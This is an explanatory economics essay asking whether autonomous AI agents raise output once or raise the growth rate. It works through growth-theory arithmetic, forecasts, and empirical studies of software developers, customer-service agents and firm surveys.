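# Does the productivity gain from autonomous AI agents raise output once, or raise the growth rate?

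## The difference between a one-time gain and faster growth

A new technology can raise the output of a firm or a country once, after which growth continues at its old rate, or it can raise the growth rate itself, so that output pulls further ahead of its old path every year. Economists call the one-time gain a level effect and a lasting rise in the growth rate a growth effect. It is not yet clear which effect autonomous AI agents have, but firms and states are already deciding how much work to hand to them and how much to keep under human approval.

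An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work without a person approving each step. Non-agentic AI answers, predicts or advises, and leaves action to people. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of an airline agent that searches for flights, compares them with the traveller's preferences, makes the booking and adjusts when a price changes halfway through. A non-agentic system would only list the flights.

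Suppose two rivals, A and B, each produce 100 units a year, grow at the same rate, and use non-agentic AI. Then A deploys autonomous agents and B does not. The autonomy premium, written p, is the percentage by which productivity with autonomous agents exceeds productivity with non-agentic AI. If, compared with having no AI, non-agentic AI raises productivity by 25% and agents raise it by 50%, the premium is 20% (1.50 divided by 1.25), because B already has the 25% gain.

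### Output over time

If the premium is a pure level effect, A's output is (1 + p) times B's from then on. With p at 20%, A produces 120 units when B produces 100. Once both have doubled their output, A produces 240 and B produces 200. The gap has grown from 20 units to 40, but the ratio is still 1.2.

A growth effect changes the ratio of A's output to B's every year. If they start with equal output and growth compounds continuously, A's output after t years is e^(Δg·t) times B's, where Δg, the growth differential, is A's annual growth rate minus B's. If A grows at 4% a year and B at 2%, the ratio is only 1.02 after one year, but it reaches 1.22 after ten years, 2.7 after fifty and 7.4 after a hundred.

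The growth effect catches up with the level effect when e^(Δg·t) equals 1 + p, that is, after

t = ln(1 + p) / Δg

years. For a 20% premium and a two-point differential this comes to about nine years. A premium of 40% would hold out for 17 years and a premium of 100% for 35. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) makes the general point that in the long run the slope of productivity matters more than its level; the formula gives the date at which the long run begins. Before that date the preference runs the other way, and an actor that cares only about the next five years should take the 20%. In accumulated output the break-even comes later still, at about 18 years if underlying output is flat.

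The distinction is slightly less sharp when the premium changes over time. While p is rising, A grows faster than B. If p climbs from 20% to 44% over nine years, A's annual growth is two percentage points higher than B's during that period. If p then stalls, A keeps a level effect of 44% but returns to its old growth rate. A lasting growth effect therefore requires a premium that keeps growing indefinitely, or at least for as long as matters to the rivals.

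Accelerating growth, which some writers call superexponential or explosive growth, is a more extreme case in which the growth rate rises as the economy or the technology gets bigger. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line. A level effect moves the line up without changing its slope, a growth effect makes it steeper, and accelerating growth bends it upward.

### Shares of the total

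Dominance is a matter of shares, so the ratio has to become a share. Let s be A's share of total output and 1 − s the share of everyone else together. Then s/(1 − s), the odds, is A's output divided by the output of all the others. The top of that fraction grows at A's rate and the bottom at the others' combined rate, so the odds grow at the difference between them:

s(t) / (1 − s(t)) = [s(0) / (1 − s(0))] · e^(Δg·t)

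An actor with 25% of total output produces a third as much as everyone else combined. A one-time gain of 20% raises that ratio from 0.33 to 0.40, which lifts the actor's share to 28.6%, where it stays. To reach half the total through a one-time gain, the actor would have to triple its output, a gain of 200%. If its output instead grows faster than everyone else's, it reaches half in about 55 years with a lead of two percentage points a year, or in about 5.5 years with a lead of twenty.

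| Years after the start | One-time gain of 20% | Differential of 2 points | Differential of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 26.9% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| 25 | 28.6% | 35.5% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 28.6% | 47.5% | over 99.9% |

In the two-point column, share grows slowly even though the advantage compounds. The yearly change in share is Δg·s·(1 − s), so an actor with a quarter of the total gains less than 0.4 percentage points in the first year, and never more than half a point in any year. The actor would also have to keep its advantage for fifty-five years, while rivals have strong reason to copy it.

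Growth rates do differ between countries by a few percentage points. In *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, Lucas (1988) reports that income per head grew 7.0% a year in South Korea and 1.4% in India between 1960 and 1980. At those rates, income doubles about every ten years in South Korea and every fifty in India (69 divided by the growth rate gives the doubling time). Korean income per head roughly tripled relative to Indian over the period. But even Singapore, the fastest-growing of the four East Asian "miracles" in his figures, grew at only 7.5%. A twenty-point gap between countries would be far outside that range, though a young firm can grow that much faster than other firms for a few years.

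This arithmetic depends on the difference in growth rates, Δg. If A and B both adopt agents and each gains two points of growth, Δg is zero. Both are richer, but neither has gained share. A can even lose share while its growth speeds up, if the others speed up more. Forecasts of AI's effect on world output, however large, therefore can't settle who will dominate. In *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026) of the European Central Bank describes Europe's problem in these relative terms, saying that if European firms adopt AI more slowly and unevenly than American ones, Europe gains less and the productivity gap across the Atlantic could widen.

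### Where the distinction comes from

In the 1940s the standard account of growth came from Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, who assumed that technology fixed the ratio of capital to output. This implied that a country with surplus labour could double its growth rate by doubling the share of income it saved and invested. Robert Solow found this implausible. His 1956 paper, *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, dropped the fixed ratio and let firms substitute capital for labour. In his model, doubling the saving rate no longer doubles the long-run growth rate.

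His argument runs through a single equation. Let k be capital per worker, f(k) output per worker, σ the fraction of output saved and n the growth rate of the workforce. Then

dk/dt = σ·f(k) − n·k

Saving adds machines, and a growing workforce spreads them more thinly. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so f(k) flattens out as k rises, and so does the saving drawn from it. The saving needed to equip new workers rises in proportion to k. At some level of k the two amounts are equal, and capital per worker stops changing. A higher saving rate raises that level. Output per worker grows faster while capital per worker rises to the new level, and then growth returns to its old rate.

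If a 1% rise in capital always raises output by α%, where α is the capital share, then long-run output per worker in Solow's model is proportional to σ^(α/(1 − α)), where σ is the saving rate. With α at one third, a country that doubles its saving rate ends up with 41% more output per worker, a one-time gain. This result depends on returns to capital diminishing far enough. In the same paper, Solow also showed a case where they do not, and income per head rises without limit. Three decades later, in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) restated the main finding without algebra. A country that raises its saving rate grows faster "for a while", but its permanent growth per unit of labour depends entirely on technological progress.

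Lucas called the two kinds of change growth effects and level effects. A growth effect changes the growth rate along a balanced path, where everything grows at a constant rate. A level effect raises or lowers the path without changing its growth rate. He thought economists neglected the difference even in sophisticated work. He used it to explain why centrally planned economies grew about as fast as market economies on the figures of the day, since their waste lowered the level of output but not its growth rate.

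His example of the confusion is the removal of trade barriers that cost a country 5% of its output. This has an enormous level effect, but if the gain takes ten years to arrive, it looks like an extra half point of growth a year. A 20% autonomy premium that arrives over ten years would likewise look like 1.8 extra points a year. An observer with A's output figures could not tell it from a two-point growth effect until the eleventh year, when the extra growth from the premium would stop.

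Forecasts are ambiguous in the same way. Lane cites a 2025 OECD projection that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade in countries such as the United States and Britain. That could be the start of permanently faster growth or, equally, a one-time gain of 4% to 14% spread over ten years.

The aggregate figures have not settled the question so far either. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*, Musalem (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported in May 2026 an estimate by the bank's staff. They used a statistical model that sorts productivity growth into high-growth and low-growth periods, and put the probability that the United States was in a high-growth period in the first quarter of 2026 at 25%. Even a figure near 100% would not have established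 a growth effect in the strict sense, because all the high-growth periods since the Second World War have ended. Musalem calls himself an optimist about AI but still considers it an open question whether its effect on growth will persist.

History gives some reason to expect a one-time gain in output rather than faster growth. Lucas noted that between 1909 and 1957, after smoothing out the business cycle, American output growth stayed within half a percentage point of 3% a year over any sizeable period. Electric power, the car and mass production spread during those decades, yet none of them visibly raised the growth rate permanently, as a technology that added two percentage points would. Growth may have slowed without them, however, in which case the steady 3% hides their contribution.

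Lucas did not think Solow's model was the whole story, though. Several poor countries had grown very fast after removing trade barriers, by more and for longer than a level effect seemed to allow, and he called this a paradox for the theory. He went on to models in which growth comes from decisions inside the economy, such as how much effort people put into learning. There, almost everything turns on one exponent. Let h be the average worker's skill, and let skill grow according to

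dh/dt = h^ζ · G(effort)

where G rises with effort. If ζ is below one, the growth rate of skill fades towards zero whatever the effort. If ζ equals one, steady effort yields steady growth, and anything that makes learning more effective is a growth effect.

The same exponent also appears in models of research. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models AI as raising research productivity by a fixed amount. If new knowledge arrives in proportion to existing knowledge, as the economist Paul Romer assumed in 1990, that increase permanently raises the growth rate. Otherwise, growth continues only if the AI keeps improving or research inputs keep growing. Economists who agree on how much agents help a researcher today could therefore still disagree about whether that help is a level effect or a growth effect.

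### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

Baily and colleagues, at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, apply the distinction to generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images and code) by comparing it with three older inventions.

The light bulb is an example of a level effect. Better lighting made work faster and safer, and productivity grew more quickly while bulbs spread through workplaces. Once every workplace had them, output per hour remained permanently higher, but its growth returned to its earlier rate.

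Baily and colleagues use the electric dynamo as their example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Factories had driven their machines with belts and shafts from a central engine. Replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy. Owners then found that they no longer had to arrange the building around the engine, and the new layouts brought a second gain. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, each a one-time gain. Growth stays high only as long as new gains follow the old ones closely enough.

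The microscope makes research more productive. Economists call it an invention of a method of invention, like the telescope and the DNA sequencer. Such a tool makes discovery easier and so raises the flow of new techniques, and Baily and colleagues credit it with a sustained increase in productivity growth. Of the three, this is the closest to a growth effect, although whether the increase lasts for decades or forever depends on the exponent in the research models.

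Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. The case for the dynamo rests mainly on how fast the core technology was improving; in mid-2025 they considered wide adoption the hardest criterion to argue for. The case for the microscope is weaker than it looks, because the evidence shows that researchers were using AI but does not measure whether research had become cheaper. That evidence consists of patents, earnings calls in which companies mentioned AI alongside research, and usage records for the AI system Claude, in which scientists accounted for about seven times as many requests as their share of employment would suggest. Baily and colleagues say that credible evidence on the cost of research would be timely. An earlier version of their paper cited a study of faster materials discovery, but the study author's university later questioned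 its reliability.

Their forecast is also more cautious than the microscope comparison suggests. They think the most likely outcome is a noteworthy contribution to the *level* of labour productivity, with the effect on growth depending on how quickly that level is reached. They point to computing, where productivity surged some fifty years after the transistor was invented. A 20% gain that takes fifty years to arrive adds less than 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. And if the gains from earlier software are running out, AI has to replace them before it can raise growth above its recent pace.

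Lane expects AI to raise both the level of productive capacity and the rate at which it grows. Steam, electricity and computers mainly made production cheaper, whereas AI may also speed up research. He assumes this rather than estimating it, and adds that tasks that are hard to automate could make the total effect much smaller.

Automation's effects on the level of output and on its growth rate can have opposite signs. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), novices acquire expertise by doing certain tasks under experts. Automating routine work that teaches novices nothing raises output, and may also raise growth if it frees experts' time. But automating the tasks novices learn from can raise output now and slow growth later. Suppose agents raise economy A's output by 20% once but lower its annual growth rate by half a percentage point, while an otherwise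 identical economy B doesn't use them. After about 36 years, A's output is level with B's again, and it then falls behind.

### The claim to test

The arithmetic suggests that A comes to dominate only if agents have a growth effect. If they have a level effect, A's output rises once, and B, which held back, keeps a smaller but stable share. If they have a growth effect that B cannot match, A's share approaches 100%, and the size of Δg determines only how long that takes.

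The share formula assumes that an actor's winnings are proportional to its output, so the claim may not hold in contests where they aren't. In a market where nearly all customers go to the cheapest seller, or in a race for a single patent, a fixed lead of 20% might be enough to win nearly all the sales or the patent, without any compounding.

If an economy's growth rate rises with its size, growth accelerates, and a one-time gain in size also raises the growth rate. Economists disagree on whether AI could cause this kind of acceleration. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models in which AI automates both production and research, and in several of them the tasks that are hardest to improve hold growth back. In another model, from 2026, growth can keep accelerating despite such bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

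## How large the gain from autonomous agents is, and whether it keeps growing

Most published figures on AI and productivity compare workers who have AI with workers who don't, so they do not measure the autonomy premium. Measuring it requires comparing agents with non-agentic AI, such as a chat assistant or a code-completion tool. Comparing unsupervised agents with supervised ones then shows how much of the premium depends on giving up oversight.

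Few studies make either comparison, and almost all of them are about software.

### Agents against assistants

In spring 2025, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues had 20 students solve programming problems with two tools, for 40 minutes each (*Code with Me or for Me?*, 2025). One was GitHub Copilot, an assistant the students already used regularly. The other was OpenHands, an agent that plans, edits files and runs code by itself. With the agent, task correctness was 35% higher and the students spent about half as much of their own time. The AI models behind the two tools were of similar quality, so most of the difference probably comes from autonomy. However, a study of 20 students and a handful of set problems is weak evidence for the size of the gain.

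Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared open-source projects that had started to use agents with similar ones that had not. They measured commits, the bundles of code changes that programmers save to a project. Commits rose 36% where agents were the project's first visible AI tool. Where programmers already used AI assistants, commits rose 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second figure rests on only 117 projects, and its margin of error runs from a loss of about 14% to a gain of about 23%, so it is only weak evidence that assistants had already delivered nearly all the speed that agents could add. Most of these 117 projects also adopted agents by July 2025, before stronger models came out late that year. Code became markedly more complex in both groups of agent adopters, which may slow later work.

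By contrast, the largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found that three generations of AI tools together raised developers' weekly commits by about 180%. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compared each adopter over 30 weeks with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier. Autocomplete raised commits by 36%. Agents that work alongside the developer added 109 percentage points, and agents that take an assignment and work on it alone added another 34.

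Many of the developers who took up agents in 2025 probably had autocomplete or a chat assistant already. If so, the 109% gain is close to the effect of autonomy alone, at least as measured in commits. The further 34% is the best available estimate of the gain from removing supervision, and is roughly 15% of what developers produced with supervised agents. But developers chose when to adopt, and may have done so just as they were getting busy, which could inflate these estimates. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of 23%. Even if all of that rise is bias, most of the effect of supervised agents remains.

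Outside software, the most detailed evidence comes from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. In August 2024 it randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise an agent that handled routine chats. The other workers had neither an agent nor an AI assistant, so the trial compares AI with no AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the routine chats became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. In another Alibaba trial, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an AI assistant for human workers also shortened chats but raised ratings. The two trials differ in too many ways to subtract one result from the other, but they suggest that letting the agent handle the conversation itself lowered customer satisfaction somewhat.

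In 35% of the agent's chats, nobody stepped in, and these were 64.6% shorter than similar chats handled by people. Where a person took over, chats ran between 10% and 41% longer. The 64.6% doesn't measure the gain from removing supervisors, because they stayed out of the chats the agent was handling well, and without them the other 65% would have gone wrong with no one to step in. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents with a person in the loop outperformed fully autonomous ones. For the agents of 2024 and 2025, dropping supervision may therefore have saved labour but lowered quality, and whether this was a net gain depended on which mattered more. Later agents need help less often, so these results probably understate what unsupervised agents can do now.

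### From code to finished software

A gain in commits matters little if the extra code never reaches users. Demirer and colleagues measured output at several stages, from lines of code to releases (the finished versions a project publishes), and found that the gain shrinks at almost every stage.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unsupervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
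| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Proposed changes sent for review | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The main figure, 30% more releases, combines the gains from autocomplete and supervised agents. Unsupervised agents could not publish releases, so their contribution is unknown. The additional gain from autonomy was 109% in commits but about 20% in releases. Even the 20% is uncertain, because the gain was 29% among users of the agent Claude Code and close to zero for two other tools. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

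The gain shrinks because writing code is only one step in making software. Suppose a release takes ten days of work, four to write the code and six to decide what to build, review the code, test it and publish it. Even if agents cut the writing time to zero, the release still takes six days, so the team becomes at most 67% more productive. The remaining steps are bottleneck tasks, meaning that AI cannot yet do them and the rest of the work yields little without them.

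In practice the limit can be tighter, because people do not always move to the steps where they are needed. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. For a step that accounts for a share s of costs, and an elasticity σ below one, an unlimited supply of that step's output multiplies the final product by at most

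(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

if effort at the other steps stays the same. With s at 40% and σ at 0.5, this gives the same 67% as the ten-day example. With σ at 0.25 it gives only 19%.

A company can loosen the limit by automating the next step too. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that pass review and enter the product). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using its records of who used AI tools and when. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09.

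Some of that increase would have happened anyway. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate of the gain was 46%. Two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though these methods probably understate a gain that grows over time. The comparison is again between AI and no AI, so the extra gain from autonomy must be some part of the total.

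The company's pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. In effect, the company had automated part of the review bottleneck. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring about sudden failures but is little evidence about slower damage to the code. No one measured what the added code was worth to customers.

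### A formula for the one-time gain

Economists often get from single tasks to a whole firm or country with one multiplication:

productivity gain ≈ share of costs affected × saving on those costs

If agents save 40% on tasks that make up 20% of costs, the gain is 8%. A firm that used to spend 100 now spends 92 on the same output. (Strictly, it can produce 8.7% more for the old 100, but the shortcut is close enough when gains are small.)

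The formula can underestimate the saving, as it did in the Alibaba trial. The routine chats were 5.8% of the total and became 16.8% shorter, so the formula predicts an overall saving of 1%. But chats became 3.2% shorter on average, because workers also got slightly faster at the chats they still handled alone. Wang and colleagues found that workers switched away from those chats less often once the agent had taken some of their load.

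The formula does not depend on time. It calculates a fixed gain from a fixed share and a fixed saving, so by construction it raises the level of output once. Forecasters usually spread this gain over the years that adoption might take and quote an annual rate. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that this rate does not apply to growth after the chosen period.

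The best-known forecasts of this kind date from 2024. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expected AI to raise total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and expected 6.8%. Both forecasts split the share of costs into several factors.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
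| Part of those tasks that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Each factor differs by at most three to one, but together the differences multiply to a factor of ten. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues used a similar formula in 2026, with a more generous range of assumptions, and estimated gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% by 2030. The 13.4% gain works out at 2.1 percentage points a year for six years, which would be an extraordinary boom by American standards but still a level effect.

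Acemoglu's formula assumes a one-time gain, so his figure can't be evidence that AI will not change the growth rate, though people sometimes cite it that way. He and his critics disagree about the size of that gain.

All three forecasts also compare AI with no AI. Estimating the autonomy premium requires running the formula twice, once for assistants and once for agents. If assistants save 25% on 20% of costs, the gain is 5%. If agents save 40% on 30% of costs, because they can also do tasks that involve taking actions, the gain is 12%. Dividing 1.12 by 1.05 gives a premium of just under 7%.

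### Repeated upgrades

The savings in the formula change whenever the agents improve. Suppose A deploys agents that raise its output by 10%, and their supplier then releases a new version each year that adds another 10%. After five years, A's output is 61% higher (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). During those years, A grows about ten percentage points faster than it otherwise would. Once the improvements stop, A's growth returns to the rate it would have had without them.

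| Years after adoption | One gain of 10% | Five yearly gains of 10% | Permanent growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 110 | 133 | 133 |
| 5 | 110 | 161 | 161 |
| 6 | 110 | 161 | 177 |
| 10 | 110 | 161 | 259 |

The figures show A's output relative to B, which uses no agents and whose output stays at 100. For the first five years, a series of upgrades and a true growth effect produce identical figures.

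A only has to keep its subscription to get this growth. B falls further behind every year even if A doesn't reinvest its profits, learn from experience or do its own research. But since the upgrades come from a supplier, B might be able to get all five at once when it adopts.

B's position also depends on how fast non-agentic AI improves. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of thirteen AI models or none, and timed them on realistic tasks. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by 8%, which raises output per hour on those tasks by about 8.7% a year. Participants used the models through an ordinary chat window, so B benefits from this improvement too. If agents improve at the same pace, A's premium over B stays the same. If agents raise output by 15% a year instead, the ratio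 of A's output to B's grows by nearly 6% a year, or about a third over five years.

Merali put his estimates into Acemoglu's framework and assumed that AI models would keep improving. This gave a projected gain of about 20% in American productivity over a decade, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66%. Much of the difference arises because Merali counted future upgrades as well as the AI that existed at the start.

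Two of his findings suggest that the premium may widen. First, chatbots raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants had to carry out those steps themselves, and agents are built to do them. Second, the models' own output improved with more training compute, but the work that people produced with the models' help did not. If people limit the quality of the work, keeping them in the loop sacrifices more quality with every generation of models. A simpler explanation is that participants had little reason to aim higher, because the bonus was the same for any grade of five or more out of seven.

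The clearest evidence that upgrades drive the gain comes from Demirer and colleagues, who tracked developers by calendar date if they had adopted a tool within three weeks of its launch. Autocomplete users in 2022 worked with essentially the same model throughout, and their gain stayed flat after an initial spike. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain settled down through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply when a stronger model, Opus 4.5, came out in November. This pattern is consistent with a series of level effects. There is little sign that adopters could sustain growth without better models, though slow growth would not show up in a window of 30 to 40 weeks.

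### Telling the two effects apart

With enough data, a researcher could test for a growth effect by following many firms that adopt agents at different dates. Let y be firm i's productivity in year t, and T the number of years since it adopted. The equation to estimate is

log(y) = a_i + c_t + b·(adopted) + g·T

where a_i is the firm's usual level, c_t captures whatever affects all firms in that year, "adopted" is 1 once the firm has agents and 0 before, and T stays at zero until then. A pure level effect gives a positive b and a g of zero, so that productivity steps up after adoption and then runs parallel to its old path. With a growth effect, g is positive and remains so for as long as anyone keeps measuring. The firms without agents have to be using non-agentic AI, or the test measures the effect of having AI at all.

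Upgrades can produce a positive g for years. To rule them out as the cause, a researcher has to compare early and late adopters on the same date, when both have the same version. If a new version lifts both groups equally and the early adopters' lead isn't growing, then using the agents for longer adds nothing, and growth will end when the upgrades do. A long period without a new version would also make it possible to rule out upgrades, but such a period is unlikely.

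In month-by-month estimates by He and colleagues, developers' output at the software company was 51% higher three months after adoption, 55% higher after six and 99% higher after nine. Only about 12% arrived immediately, and the rest rose with the amount of AI-written code a developer had accumulated. That later rise could come from learning, better models, or productive people using the tools more. When the researchers tried to isolate the effect of each new model, they found as large an effect for a made-up release in August 2025, when no model launched, as for the real ones. The gain was still rising when their data ended, so whether it levels off is unknown.

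Slow adoption also makes a one-time gain look like faster growth in national statistics until the full gain has arrived. Lucas described the same problem for trade barriers. Tracking each firm from the date it adopted agents avoids it.

Early costs distort measured productivity in a different way. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, the economist Chad Syverson describes the productivity J-curve. To use a technology like AI well, firms have to retrain staff and redesign how they work. Accountants count the salaries of the people doing this work as costs, but they do not count the improved organisation as output. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity at first. Later, the improved organisation helps the firm produce more, but accountants do not count it as an input either, so measured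 productivity rises above true productivity.

Suppose a firm's agents will eventually raise its output by 20%, but it first assigns 5% of its staff to reorganisation for two years. Its measured output falls from 100 to 95, then rises to 120. An analyst who started measuring at the low point would see a 26% rise, spread over however many years the recovery took, and might well mistake it for faster growth, while one who stopped measuring there would conclude that agents do not work. For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that measurements could understate productivity for well over a decade.

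### Firms and the national figures so far

Executives report small gains and expect larger ones. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives in the United States, mostly in late 2025. On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker at their firms by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a 3.0% gain in 2026. Their estimates of AI's effects on revenue and staff numbers imply smaller gains of 0.6% in 2025 and 1.8% in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delayed revenue and quality improvements that do not yet show up in sales, which would fit the J-curve. Executives may also be overestimating the benefits of a technology they have just paid for.

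For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed a broader group of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three. Neither survey separates agents from chat assistants, and an expected rise from one year to the next would appear early on whether agents raise output once or raise the growth rate.

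American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Syverson notes that the pickup began when investment in AI was still small, so AI probably didn't start it, though it may be contributing by now. Industries that use more AI have seen somewhat larger improvements, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Earlier technologies with similarly broad uses added between 1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade or two. If AI follows the same pattern, it will raise growth for about that long, but the lasting effect will be a one-time increase in the level of output.

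Federal Reserve staff also conclude, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far. They think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI, but they expect large and lasting effects from AI eventually. They report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so a large productivity gain at the few firms that use agents heavily could be hard to see in the national figures. If firms that make up 5% of the economy became 20% more productive over two years, national productivity would grow by an extra half a percentage point a year, which is less than the pickup they attribute mainly to other causes.

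## Reinvestment in a whole economy

When agents raise a country's output, the country can invest more without consuming less. The extra machines, buildings and computers raise output again, and part of that increase pays for still more capital. In Solow's model, each round of reinvestment adds less than the one before, so the process doesn't produce lasting growth.

### Why the loop runs down

A common version of the model is

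Y = q·K^α·L^(1 − α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, q total factor productivity and α the capital share, about one third. Suppose country A saves a fixed fraction of its output and agents raise q by 20%. Output jumps by 20%, and so does saving, which in time lifts capital 20% above its old path. But 20% more capital raises output by only 6.3%, because there are no more workers than before. That 6.3% pays for 6.3% more capital, which adds 2.1% to output, and the next round adds 0.7%. Multiplying all the rounds together gives

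(1 + p)^(1 + α + α² + …) = (1 + p)^(1/(1 − α))

With p at 20% and α at one third, this is 1.2 to the power of 1.5, or 1.31. Reinvestment raises the gain from 20% to 31%, but the effect is still on the level of output, not its long-run growth rate.

Output takes decades to gain even the extra 11 points. The remaining gap shrinks each year by (1 − α) times the sum of depreciation and trend growth. If 5% of capital wears out each year and the economy grows by 3%, that is two thirds of 8%, or 5.3%, so the gap halves about every 13 years. In the first year after the jump, A grows half a percentage point faster than an otherwise identical country B. Thirteen years later, it grows a quarter of a point faster.

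Foreign investment could make A's output rise sooner. Agents raise the return on capital in A, which gives savers in B a reason to invest there. But part of the income from the new capital would go to its owners abroad.

### When machines replace workers

The loop runs down because machines accumulate faster than workers. If machines could do the workers' jobs, it might not run down at all. The growth of capital is

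saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose A saves 25% of its output, produces 0.32 units of output a year for each unit of capital, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Its capital then grows by 3% a year (0.25 × 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.03). A 20% productivity gain raises output per unit of capital to 0.384 and capital growth to 4.6% a year.

Up to this point, whether machines can replace workers makes no difference. With α at one third, output grows more slowly than capital, so output per unit of capital falls back to 0.32 and growth returns to 3%. With α at 1, output keeps pace with capital, so the ratio stays at 0.384 and the economy grows at 4.6% a year. In that case, the 20% productivity gain also permanently raises the growth rate, by 1.6 percentage points.

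The table shows A's output for three values of α. B is the same economy without the gain, and its output is set at 100 throughout.

| Years after the gain | α = 1/3 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 | 125 | 138 | 141 |
| 25 | 129 | 165 | 179 |
| 50 | 131 | 213 | 267 |
| 100 | 131 | 307 | 594 |

A standard objection to the last column, made in Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, is that it needs α to be exactly 1, because diminishing returns eventually set in if α is even slightly lower. This is correct, but the table shows that the gain can take a long time to level off. With α at 0.9, it levels off at about 520%, with a half-life of 87 years. For the first 25 years, A's rivals would see little difference between that and a permanent growth effect.

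Saving matters more as α rises. In Solow's model a lower saving rate only lowers the level of output, but with α at 1 it permanently lowers growth. If A's saving rate fell from 25% to 20% after the gain, growth would be 2.7%, less than before agents arrived. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the two growth rates differ only because saving responds differently.

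### Bottleneck tasks in production

Between one third and 1, the value of α depends on how much of the economy's work machines do and on how much people spend on that work. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira that takes only the first of these into account. Production requires many tasks. People do each task until someone automates it, and capital does it from then on. The exponent α is the combined importance of the automated tasks, and output per worker grows in the long run at

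g / (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of total factor productivity. With g at 1%, growth is 1.5% when α is one third, 2% when it is one half and 3% when it is two thirds. In this model, automating any further part of the economy permanently raises the growth rate. If it were right, deploying agents would have a growth effect long before they could do everything.

The steady American growth that Lucas described contradicts this prediction. So does capital's share of income, which stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century despite continuing automation. The weak point in Zeira's model is its assumption that each task keeps the same share of total spending however cheap it becomes. In reality, farming and manufacturing became far more productive and their share of the economy shrank. Aghion and colleagues take this observation from the economist William Baumol and conclude that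 whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

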